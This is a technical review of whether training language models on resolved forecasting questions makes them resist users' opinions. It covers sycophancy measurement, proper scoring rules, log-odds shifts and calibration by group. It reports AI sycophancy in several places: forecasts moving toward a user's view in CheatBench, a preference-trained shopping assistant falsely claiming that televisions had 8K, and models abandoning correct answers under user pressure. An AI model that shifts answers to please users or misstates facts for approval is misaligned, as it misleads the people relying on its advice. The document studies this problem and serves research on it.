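# Whether training language models for forecasting accuracy makes them resist a user's opinion

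## Forecast accuracy, calibration and agreement with the user

Language models can estimate the probability of a future event, so they could advise people who have decisions to make. For example, an official might ask one how likely a new housing policy is to meet its target within two years, and the model might answer 40%. If the minister behind the policy then asks the same question but adds that the policy will work, the model might answer 60%.

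The 60% forecast could be better, or only closer to the minister's opinion. The minister may know relevant things that the official left out, in which case the forecast should move somewhat. If the minister knows nothing relevant, the extra twenty points don't help anyone who has to budget for the policy.

A good forecasting record does not settle which it was, because forecasting tests normally use neutral prompts: questions asked without any sign of what the user thinks. Take two models that both tell the official 40% and agree on every other neutral prompt. One stays at 40% for the minister and the other goes to 60%. Their accuracy scores are identical. The difference appears only on an opinion prompt, which is the same question with the user's view, confidence or status added. (Pushback is a separate test. There the user disputes an answer that the model has already given, as when the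 minister replies that 40% is too low.)

In *CheatBench*, a benchmark of cheating by AI systems, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked each model seven forecasting questions, first alone, then with a line from a user in the field who expected the event, then with a line from one who doubted it. In one item, a self-described neuroscientist asks for the probability that a treatment halting Alzheimer's disease wins approval by 2040. The team collected 100 replies per prompt and measured how far the average forecast moved toward the user's view as a share of the distance to that end of the scale, so a move from 40% to 60% counts as a third. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved 1–7% of that distance when the user expected the event and 22–34% when the user doubted it. DeepSeek moved about half the distance in both cases. The team chose these seven questions because models had moved in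 both directions on them in earlier screening, so the results show that the failure happens but are weak evidence of how often. The models were also general-purpose assistants, so the results don't show whether a model trained specifically to forecast would move less.

### Training and scoring a forecaster

Outcome training means training a model on forecasting questions with a reward computed from what happened, not from anyone's opinion of the answer. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, added news headlines from before the forecast date, and had a model output one probability for each question. A 70% forecast that a bill will pass receives a higher reward if the bill passes than if it fails.

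A correctness reward, often called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), applies to answers that a program can check. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the model receives a fixed reward if the checker confirms its answer and zero otherwise, regardless of how confident it was. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that treating a confident error like a cautious guess can make a model's stated confidence less reliable even while its accuracy rises.

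Preference training pushes a model toward responses that people prefer, or that a model predicting their choices scores highly. If a rater compares a warm reply to a weak business plan with a critical one and picks the warm one, training makes warm replies more likely. Preference training is therefore an obvious possible cause of a model's habit of agreeing with users.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should occur. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the missing quality "sharpness", meaning how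 concentrated the forecasts are, and want forecasts to be as sharp as calibration allows.

The Brier score of an individual forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the housing policy succeeds, a forecast of 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it fails, the two scores swap. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Turtel and colleagues used the negative of the Brier score as their reward.

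One result therefore proves little, since the agreeable 60% beats 40% whenever the policy happens to work. What counts is the score that a forecaster should expect before the result is in. Write p for the probability the forecaster believes, q for the one it states, and Y for the outcome:

E[(q − Y)²] = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) reflects the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on q. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true belief. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same expectation with the sign reversed, as a reward. In the example, a forecaster who believes 40% expects a score of 0.24 from saying so, and saying 60% out of courtesy to the minister worsens the expected score by 0.04, to 0.28.

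A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes, so a proper rule encourages honest forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery call the rule strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score, as with the Brier score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes a game in which a player quotes a distribution, Nature reveals the result, and the player receives a penalty that depends on both.

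Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. For example, if the penalty is the absolute gap instead of the squared gap, a forecaster who believes the policy has a 40% chance of success expects a penalty of 0.4(1 − q) + 0.6q, or 0.4 + 0.2q. This is smallest at q = 0, so the forecaster does best by reporting a 0% chance.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the amount a forecaster expects to lose by misreporting its belief, here 0.04, also measures the value of information that would move its belief across the same gap. Moving from 40% to 60% therefore improves the expected score by 0.04 if the minister's remark justifies the move, and worsens it by 0.04 if the remark justifies no change. The scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting what it believes, but it doesn't determine what the forecaster should believe after hearing the minister.

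### Measuring a shift in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of changes in a stated probability. A move from 50% to 55% is minor, but going from 95% to 99%, which is fewer percentage points, cuts the stated chance of failure from one in twenty to one in a hundred. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026), which measures how far a model's support for a claim follows the user's attitude, uses this comparison to argue for log-odds.

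An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the log-odds, and going from 95% to 99% adds 1.65.

The log-odds shift is the change in a forecast's log-odds between the neutral prompt and the opinion prompt. The official's 40% has log-odds of −0.405 and the minister's 60% has +0.405, so the shift is 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.25 (e^0.81). The same shift moves a forecast by fewer percentage points near the top of the scale than in the middle. A model that began at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, would end at about 95%, or odds of about 20 to 1, a rise of 5 points instead of 20.

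*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a framework for separating sycophancy from reasonable updating, also uses log-odds. It calls a model's stated probabilities its "beliefs" without assuming anything about the model's internal workings. In its example, a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7, then raises it to 0.95 after the user states an opinion and offers no other evidence. That is a log-odds shift of 2.1, or an eightfold increase in the odds.

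Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an event by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event will not. Moving from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds by 2.25, so the move is justified only if the minister is 2.25 times as likely to promise success for a policy that will succeed as for one that will fail.

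Ministers seldom predict that their own policies will fail, so a minister's prediction of success is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ministers predict success for 95% of the policies that go on to succeed and 90% of those that go on to fail. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, so if the user is a minister who predicts success, a forecaster who gave the policy a 40% chance should move to about 41%. If the forecaster moves to 60% instead, the other nineteen points are sycophancy, which means moving an answer toward the user's view by more than that view justifies as evidence.

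*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes sycophancy more broadly, as optimising for user approval at the expense of truth, safety or appropriate role boundaries, and includes excessive emotional validation. The narrower sense is the useful one for forecasts, and it covers answers that move toward the user's opinion without reversing. Botas and colleagues give the example of an employee who has met the clients and is nearly certain that a deal will collapse. The boss is convinced it will close, and the employee says that it might not work out but there is still hope, which leans toward the boss's view without endorsing it.

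### Evidence, opinion and pressure

How far a model should shift its forecast depends on what the user tells it. If a minister reports that a pilot scheme in two cities met its targets, a model that ignored this fact would forecast less accurately. A minister who says only that the policy will work has given an opinion, which is evidence to the extent that the minister's opinions predict results. Saying that a loyal adviser would agree is pressure and should not change the forecast.

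In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) use a medical example to distinguish evidence from pressure. A user who explains how the body absorbs and clears a drug gives the model evidence to weigh, while one who claims to be a doctor and demands agreement on that basis is only applying pressure. They want a model's answers to stay the same when only the pressure changes, and to differ when the evidence in the prompt points the other way. Both conditions are needed, because a model that repeated 40% whatever anyone told it would resist all pressure but be useless as a forecaster.

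Opinions are harder to classify as pressure or evidence. Mohsin and colleagues list "As an expert, I believe..." among their examples of pressure, whereas Atwell and colleagues hold that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as a piece of evidence. For forecasting, Atwell and colleagues seem to be right. A neuroscientist's hunch about Alzheimer's drugs carries some information, and a forecaster that always ignored such hunches would lose accuracy. But a tester then has to say how much weight the hunch deserves, and can't determine that from the prompt alone.

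Atwell and colleagues control for this by asking for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion attributed to a third party, then with the same opinion attributed to the user. If the model's probability moves further for "I believe" than for "Emma believes", the extra movement comes from whose opinion it is. Botas and colleagues instead try to exclude evidence. They choose claims on which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and they discard prompts that contain new evidence. They accept that deference is sometimes correct, as when a patient believes a doctor's diagnosis.

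Neither method fits the minister's case perfectly. A stranger called Emma is a poor substitute for someone who has seen the department's internal figures, and questions on which the user can have no special knowledge leave out the cases where advice matters most. *CheatBench* makes no such correction, so its score counts the whole shift toward the self-described neuroscientist, including any part that their expertise would justify.

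### Two expectations about outcome training

Training for forecasting accuracy might make a model resist a user's opinion because it changes what the model is rewarded for. Preference training rewards approval at the end of a conversation, before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping assistant on immediate ratings from a simulated customer and saw satisfaction rise while the customer's real benefit fell. One model trained this way told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had the feature, when none did. A model trained on ratings given after the simulated customer saw the likely result of the purchase told the truth. Outcome training goes further by scoring the model against what actually happened, so flattery earns no reward. The benefits might also spread beyond forecasting. Chandak, Goel and colleagues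 (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, found that calibration gains from forecasting training carried over to popular benchmarks in other areas. If this view is right, a model that has learned to state honest probabilities should keep doing so when a powerful user disagrees.

Even if the argument about incentives is right, training for accuracy may not make a model resist a user's opinion, because a reward shapes behaviour on the prompts that appear in training. The prompts used by Turtel and colleagues contain a question and some headlines, but no user opinion. A model could learn to forecast well from such prompts and still defer to users as much as it did before. It may well have a habit of deferring, since developers often start from a model that has already been through preference training. In *Tulu 3*, for example, the correctness reward came after that stage.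 A model can also defer when it knows the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines cases in which a model answers a factual question correctly on its own but switches to a wrong answer once the user states a mistaken opinion.

Most of the evidence for choosing between these views is indirect. No published experiment appears to have added a user's opinion to an outcome-trained forecaster's questions and measured the log-odds shift. Sarfati and colleagues studied such a forecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR-type rewards, but they inserted fabricated evidence into its prompts rather than a user's opinion. Phan and colleagues asked the right kind of question, but of general-purpose assistants. Other experiments differ in the training, the task or the form of the pressure, and their relevance to the minister's 60% depends on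 how large those differences are.

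## What outcome scoring rewards when the user states an opinion

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by adjusting its forecast exactly as much as the user's opinion warrants as evidence. Outcome training can teach a model how much to adjust only if the training prompts include users' opinions, and the adjustment it learns depends on how often those users were right.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance on the neutral prompt, and that 60% of such events do happen. A user then says that the event will happen. Write L for the likelihood ratio of this remark: how much likelier the user is to make it when the event will happen than when it won't. By Bayes' rule, the best new forecast q satisfies

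ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(0.6/0.4) + ln(L)

The first term on the right, 0.405, is the log-odds of the neutral forecast. The second is the log-odds shift that the opinion justifies.

Confidence and seniority raise L only if they are associated with more accurate predictions. A manager who predicts success for every project has an L of 1, because they would have said the same about a project that was going to fail. Someone who is right 75% of the time, both about events that happen and about events that don't, has an L of 0.75/0.25, or 3.

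### A user who knows nothing relevant

If L is 1, then ln(L) is zero and the best forecast stays at 60%. Suppose the forecaster moves by 1.0 in log-odds anyway, perhaps because it started out as an agreeable assistant. Its log-odds rise from 0.405 to 1.405, which is a probability of about 80%. The event still has a 60% chance, so the expected Brier score worsens from 0.240 to

0.6 × (1 − 0.803)² + 0.4 × 0.803² ≈ 0.281

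Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this kind of loss the miscalibration penalty. The penalty here is 0.041. It would be zero under a correctness reward, because stated confidence doesn't affect that reward.

Deferring to the user by forecasting 80% instead of 60% lowers the score only on average. The event happens six times in ten, and in those cases 80% scores 0.12 better than 60%. In the other four cases it scores 0.28 worse. This matters for training because Chandak and colleagues, for example, drew several answers to each prompt and scored them all against the same outcome. When the event happened, the answer that deferred to the user would have earned the higher reward. The training would push the forecast back to 60% only over many prompts.

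Training can discourage an unjustified shift toward the user's opinion only if its prompts contain opinions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of this kind of training as the highest average reward over a dataset of prompts. If a share s of the prompts contains an uninformative "yes", the shift worsens the average score by 0.041 × s, or about 0.02 when half the prompts do. If the prompts contain only questions and news articles, s is zero and the shift has no effect on the average score. A model that would stay at 60% for this user then gets the same scores throughout training as one that would go to 80%.

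### When users in training are well informed

Now suppose the training prompts do contain opinions, from users with an L of 3. A "yes" from one of them raises the odds from 1.5 to 4.5, so the best forecast is about 82%. A "no" lowers the odds to 0.5, or about 33%. Giving these opinions the right weight, rather than ignoring them, improves the expected Brier score from 0.240 to 0.182. Outcome training therefore correctly teaches the model to defer to these users.

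The shift for a "yes" is ln(3), or 1.10, slightly more than the shift of 1.0 in the earlier example of pure sycophancy. If the manager who always predicts success later uses the model, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes that manager from other users, the model will predict 82% for events that happen 60% of the time. Its expected score will be 0.288, worse than if it had ignored the manager. This error can occur without any reward for user approval, because the model applies what it correctly learned about one group of users to another.

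Medical imaging has a close parallel. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink therefore recorded a doctor's opinion. It may also have carried information that the rest of the photograph lacked, in which case the most accurate model on the training data had to use it. But a diagnostic tool is supposed to help doctors form that judgement, so the ink would normally be missing in real use.

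When Chandak and colleagues generated forecasting questions from news articles, over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer outright. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for leaked answers. After the team removed the leaks, the same training improved its forecasting.

Something similar may explain the behaviour of the forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues tested. It got 86–94% of questions right when the news passages in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% when they didn't, so relying on the passages greatly improved its accuracy. The team then planted one misleading article in each of 489 prompts. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%. The forecasting training isn't necessarily the cause,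 since a model without it might adopt false evidence just as often. Still, a model that had learned to weigh sources sceptically should have resisted more often. An article also differs from a user's opinion, since it reports facts that would matter if they were true.

### Checking calibration by what the user said

A model can be calibrated on neutral prompts but badly miscalibrated when users state an opinion. This happens if a forecaster always shifts its log-odds by 1.0 toward the user's view, even though users' opinions carry no information. When its neutral forecast is 60% and the user says yes, it states 80%, but only 60% of these events happen.

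Adding opinion prompts to the evaluation may not be enough to reveal that a model shifts its forecasts toward the user's opinion. Suppose the model states 60% on 1,000 such prompts. In half of them, the user said yes and the model moved up from a correct 36%. In the other half, the user said no and the model moved down from a correct 80%. About 580 of the 1,000 events happen, so the model looks well calibrated overall. But the events happen about 36% of the time when the user said yes and 80% of the time when the user said no. Every forecast was off by at least 20 points, and the errors nearly cancel when the two groups are combined.

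*Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) describes this as a general weakness of calibration: forecasts can be calibrated overall and have little to do with the actual frequencies in particular subgroups. The stricter requirement, multicalibration, is that forecasts be calibrated within each of many groups at once. For a forecaster under user pressure, the obvious groups are the prompts where the user said yes, those where the user said no and those where the user said nothing. Writing q for the forecast, Y for the outcome and U for what the user said, the condition is

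E[Y | q = v, U = u] = v for every v and u

The diagnostic is to group forecasts on resolved questions by what the user said, then compare the model's probabilities with the observed frequencies in each group. With 100 "yes" prompts whose true frequency is 60%, chance moves the observed frequency by about 5 points, so a 20-point error would be easy to detect. A 5-point error would take about 400 such prompts to detect. The main test set that Chandak and colleagues built has 302 questions, so splitting it this way would reveal only large errors.

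The tester also has to choose where the opinions come from. If the tester assigns "yes" and "no" at random, the opinions carry no information, and any shift worsens the expected score. But a model that had correctly learned to trust real users would fail this test. Using real users' opinions avoids that problem, though the result then applies only to users like them. The log-odds shift is also useful because it compares two versions of the same question, so the tester doesn't need to know the outcome. Such matched comparisons, which D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive evaluations, can measure how far the opinion moved the forecast. The comparison of groups, which they call a stratified evaluation, can measure whether the forecast should have moved.

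A model can be calibrated across all the "yes" prompts and still be miscalibrated for each kind of user. Suppose half of the users are right three times in four, the other half say yes or no at random, and the model can't tell them apart. The best forecast after a "yes" is then 71%, but 82% of the events happen when the user is well informed and 60% when the user is guessing. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) give a similar example with hospitals in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. If a classifier assigns patients a 0.9 probability of illness, and the true rate among them is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another, it may be relying on a cue whose meaning changes from place to place. They prove, for simple linear models, that a classifier calibrated across enough sufficiently different environments gives no weight to such cues.

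In the example with two kinds of user, the only forecast calibrated for both groups is 60%, whatever the user says. A model that always forecasts 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.240, while one that adjusts its forecast to every user's opinion has a better (lower) expected score of 0.226. Outcome scoring therefore rewards the adjustment, even though the resulting forecast is wrong for each kind of user taken separately. Anyone who wants a model to resist uninformed users here must either accept some loss of accuracy or give the model more information about who is speaking.

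Atwell and colleagues offer a check that doesn't require outcomes. They ask the model for its forecast without the evidence, the probability of the evidence if the event happens and if it doesn't, and its forecast with the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the first three answers imply a value for the fourth. For example, a model contradicts itself if it says a user is equally likely to say yes whether or not the event happens, but raises its forecast from 60% to 80% when the user says yes. The check can't detect a model that overestimates how informative its users' opinions are and updates consistently with that estimate, so it complements calibration by group but doesn't replace it.

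### How far the theory of calibration reaches

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that a forecaster is close to calibrated if no gentle adjustment of its forecasts would much improve its score under a proper scoring rule. This result doesn't guarantee calibration within groups, because the adjustment depends only on the forecast and so can't treat a 60% given to an optimist differently from a 60% given to a pessimist.

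*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a stronger result, which covers any group that a small neural network could pick out from the input, such as the prompts where the user said yes. If forecasts in that group are 20 points too high, a slightly larger network could lower the average squared error by copying the original and subtracting 20 points whenever the user says yes. So a network close to the minimum squared error can't have a large mistake of this kind, except at a limited number of network sizes.

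The guarantee limits a group's average error multiplied by its share of the training distribution, so it weakens as the group gets rarer. If that product is at most 0.01, forecasts can be off by an average of 2 percentage points in a group that makes up half of the prompts, and by 50 in a group that makes up 2%. There is no limit for a group that never appears. According to the paper, the theorem also concerns what networks can represent and doesn't cover the algorithms people use to train them. At best, it supports adding opinions to many of the training prompts.

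### Reasons to expect resistance anyway

Models often carry habits beyond their training prompts, so forecasting training could make a model resist a user's opinion even though the training score doesn't reward resistance. One argument for this is that forecasting teaches a general habit of weighing evidence. Chandak and colleagues put up to five news extracts in each training prompt, and a model that learns how much to rely on an extract might judge a user's remark the same way.

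The argument assumes that rewarding good answers produces something like Bayesian weighing. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. Over five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user preferred, so it could work out the user's tastes. Before training, the model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, which is roughly chance. It agreed 69% of the time after training on the users' true choices, and 84% after training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations. So training on outcomes does teach some weighing of evidence, but less than training on a good reasoner's answers. The comparison with forecasting is loose, because the model was trained by supervised learning on single choices, not rewarded for stated probabilities.

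It also assumes that the habit carries over to different prompts. The gains that Chandak and colleagues found outside forecasting were on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test factual knowledge and reasoning. Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to a correctness reward and trained a model on questions that require combining several passages. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 on such questions and averaged 0.21 on six other datasets. The second figure is much lower than the untrained model's 0.40, but seven times the error on the kind of question the model was trained on.

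Transfer can also fail completely. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training with a Brier reward cut calibration error on trivia-style questions from 42% to 16%, but left it almost unchanged on school mathematics problems (32% before training, 33% after). A reward based on a different measure of uncertainty did transfer, giving an error of 3% on the mathematics problems, so small choices in training seem to matter a lot. These results all concern transfer between subjects, and a model could be well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics but still give way whenever a user disagreed.

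There is some evidence that ordinary models don't weigh opinions by their source. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and that it barely mattered whether the user claimed to be a beginner or advanced. If expertise makes opinions more informative, a model using likelihood ratios should have agreed with advanced users more often. Forecasting training would therefore have to teach models to weigh opinions by their source, since they don't appear to do so already.

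The other argument for transfer is that outcome training never rewards approval, which is true as long as the reward depends only on results. But withholding that reward doesn't remove sycophancy left over from preference training, and training on neutral prompts doesn't directly discourage it. The argument is stronger for a model that hasn't had preference training, such as the one Damani and colleagues started from, which had only been pretrained to predict text. Inherited sycophancy is less likely in such a model but still possible, because it could have learned deference from the way people write to each other.

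### Reasons to doubt it

D'Amour and colleagues give the main theoretical reason for doubt. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on data like the training data. They found that such models can behave very differently on new kinds of input, even when they differ only in the random seed used in training. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of health outcomes from patient records. The forecasters that give 60% and 80% to the same uninformed user are examples of such models.

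Although the score doesn't determine whether a model resists a user's opinion, the starting model and the training method may. If training changes a model no more than the rewards require, a model that starts out deferential should stay that way. If honest forecasting and resistance to pressure depend on the same internal mechanisms, strengthening one might strengthen the other. A developer could test whether resistance is left to chance by training several forecasters that differ only in the random seed and comparing their log-odds shifts. Widely varying shifts would mean that it is. Similar shifts would suggest that the starting model or the training method determines the result, and a comparison with the model before training would show whether it had become more or less deferential.

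Work on how models process opinions gives some reason to expect that the habit of agreeing with users will survive training for forecasting accuracy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports that, in factual questions, a stated opinion enters the model's processing several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases the retrieval. Training on neutral prompts might improve retrieval without changing how the model processes opinions, because those prompts contain none. But better retrieval could also be harder to bias, so the finding doesn't settle whether the habit would survive. It would help to know whether opinions affect forecasts, which involve judgement as well as recall, in the same way.

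The last objection is that a model may treat forecasting as a separate activity. Its training prompts have a fixed layout, with a question, background, rules for deciding the result and a place for the probability, whereas the minister's question about the housing policy would more likely come up in conversation. Even a change of question format within forecasting can matter. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on questions with free-form answers didn't improve performance on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. But their calibration gains did extend to benchmarks outside forecasting, so the model can't have confined everything it learned to one layout. Those benchmarks still required an answer and a probability, which makes them very different from a conversation with someone who wants to hear good news.

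This objection also depends on where the opinion appears. If the minister's remark is in the usual forecasting layout, the model may well respond as a forecaster. If it comes halfway through a friendly conversation, the model may return to its older habits as an assistant. A model could therefore appear resistant in a test that uses only the forecasting layout and still tell the minister 60% in conversation.

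## Language models trained on resolved forecasting questions

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no experiment that added a user's opinion to the prompt of a model trained on resolved forecasting questions. The searches were narrow, so such a test may exist elsewhere. Researchers have published a good deal about how they trained these models, what the training changed and what the prompts contained. These details show what the models could have learned about other people's opinions, and they affect how researchers should test them.

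### A model trained on Polymarket questions

Turtel and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned step-by-step reasoning from the outputs of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. They collected 10,000 Polymarket questions that had already resolved. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. The model saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because repeating them taught it the outcomes. Later runs mixed in about 100,000 questions written by software.

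The test used 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. The team used another language model to find and remove questions whose headlines revealed the result. The most accurate version combined seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
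| After outcome training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the forecasting gap between the original small model and the market. The trained model also outperformed o1, a much larger reasoning model. A version trained on only the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the extra questions or on combining forecasts.

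The team also simulated a one-share bet on every test question, buying when the model's probability was above the market price and selling when it was below. The trained model made $52 on a total stake of $433, and o1 made $39. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market put at 40–60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. The prompts contained headlines but no prices, so these results show that the model had some information of its own, but not that it would stick to a forecast after seeing someone else's.

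### Extreme forecasts and damaged calibration

The first version of this training produced forecasts that were too extreme, with 39.3% below 10% or above 90% and many exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron, the model reasoned that this was extremely unlikely and gave a probability of 0.000.

The cause was how the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scales rewards. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which puts easy and hard questions on the same scale but also discards the size of the errors.

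Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model gives two answers, 80% and 95%. If the event happens, the 95% forecast scores better by 0.0375. If it doesn't, the 95% forecast scores worse by 0.2625. On average, the overconfident forecast scores worse by 0.0225, as it should under a proper scoring rule. But with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns the better score into +1 and the worse score into −1, however large the gap. The 95% forecast scores better 80% of the time, so its average is +0.6 and training pushes the model towards it. Turtel and colleagues drew four answers per question, which makes the arithmetic more complicated, but the bias has the same source.

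Leaving out the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some answers then mixed English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. For the largest runs, the team added a scorer that reduced the reward for stray languages, nonsense or a missing explanation, and could increase it for a good explanation. The reward therefore depended on language and explanations as well as outcomes, but no part of it depended on agreeing with anyone. In this version, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

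Extreme forecasts make it harder to measure how much a user's opinion sways a model. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so a tester can't compute a log-odds shift from it. Near 0 or 1, a given log-odds shift changes the forecast by only a few percentage points, so an overconfident model can seem to resist the user's opinion.

The scoring rule used in training also affects a model's calibration. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions with each of five strictly proper scoring rules. Calibration error on 965 test questions was 0.110 before training. It fell to 0.043 with a logarithmic score, 0.057 with the Brier score and 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on errors near 50%.

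The team in that experiment trained the Brier and logarithmic versions with three random seeds each, so an opinion test could already compare log-odds shifts between seeds. Only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes", which probably explains why the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original did. Such a model might keep giving low probabilities after an optimistic user speaks even if it doesn't resist users' opinions, so the test also needs pessimistic users.

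Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that training on single outcomes damages calibration in practice. They trained a model to estimate win probabilities during American football games. Because the result of a single game is a noisy target, training on it corrupted the model's written reasoning. They got better results by rewarding estimates close to the share of past games that teams had won from similar positions, while preventing the updates from changing the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the betting market's calibration.

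Their first finding doesn't hold in every case, since all five versions of GPT-OSS-120B learned from single outcomes and became better calibrated. Their remedy is also hard to apply to the minister's housing policy, because football has thousands of comparable situations and a new policy may have none. But the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises the result. If a model's explanations don't reflect how it reached its forecast, readers can't use them to tell whether the user's opinion influenced the forecast.

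### OpenForecaster and rewards for open-ended answers

Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, mainly on open-ended questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They mostly avoided yes-or-no questions because a model that reasons badly still gets about half of them right and is rewarded for it. Language models wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and filtering left 52,183. The team added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A later version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

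OpenForecaster gives its best guess and the probability that the guess is right. Write p for the true chance that the guess is right and q for the stated probability. The Brier part of the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct guess and −q² for a wrong one, so its expected value is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

The expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. Damani and colleagues had used the same reward for question answering, under the name RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as a correctness reward of 1 or 0 minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

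The same book explains why the confidence penalty has to be bounded. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. It could score higher, at zero, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. With a Brier penalty, the expected score for an honest attempt is p², where p is the chance of being right. That is 0.25 in this example and above zero whenever the model has any chance of being right, so trying to answer is always better.

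An unlikely guess, though, is only slightly better than answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, compared with zero for "Unknown". When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on this reward alone, it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, so they added an extra point for a correct answer. This raises the expected reward of the 10% guess to 0.11 without changing the best value of q. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved with no loss in the Brier score. A third model, trained on correctness alone, became so overconfident that its Brier-based score fell below zero, worse than if it had stated zero confidence in every answer.

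The extra point for correctness changes what counts as sycophancy. If a model has no idea who will become prime minister and the user suggests a name, adopting that name at 10% confidence may be the best available answer, but adopting it at 60% because the user sounded sure would be sycophantic. A tester also has to compare probabilities for the same event. If the user's suggestion changes the model's guess from one politician to another, the two probabilities refer to different events, so their difference isn't a log-odds shift. Yes-or-no questions avoid this, as does asking for the probability of the same named answer in both prompts.

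OpenForecaster answered 33% of the 302 test questions correctly and had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which has 15 times as many parameters. Much of what it learned was to be less confident. When asked which country would face a new 25% American tariff by the end of July 2025, it initially answered South Korea with 85% confidence, but late in training it answered China with 30% confidence. The correct answer was India, so both were wrong, but the second answer hurt its score much less.

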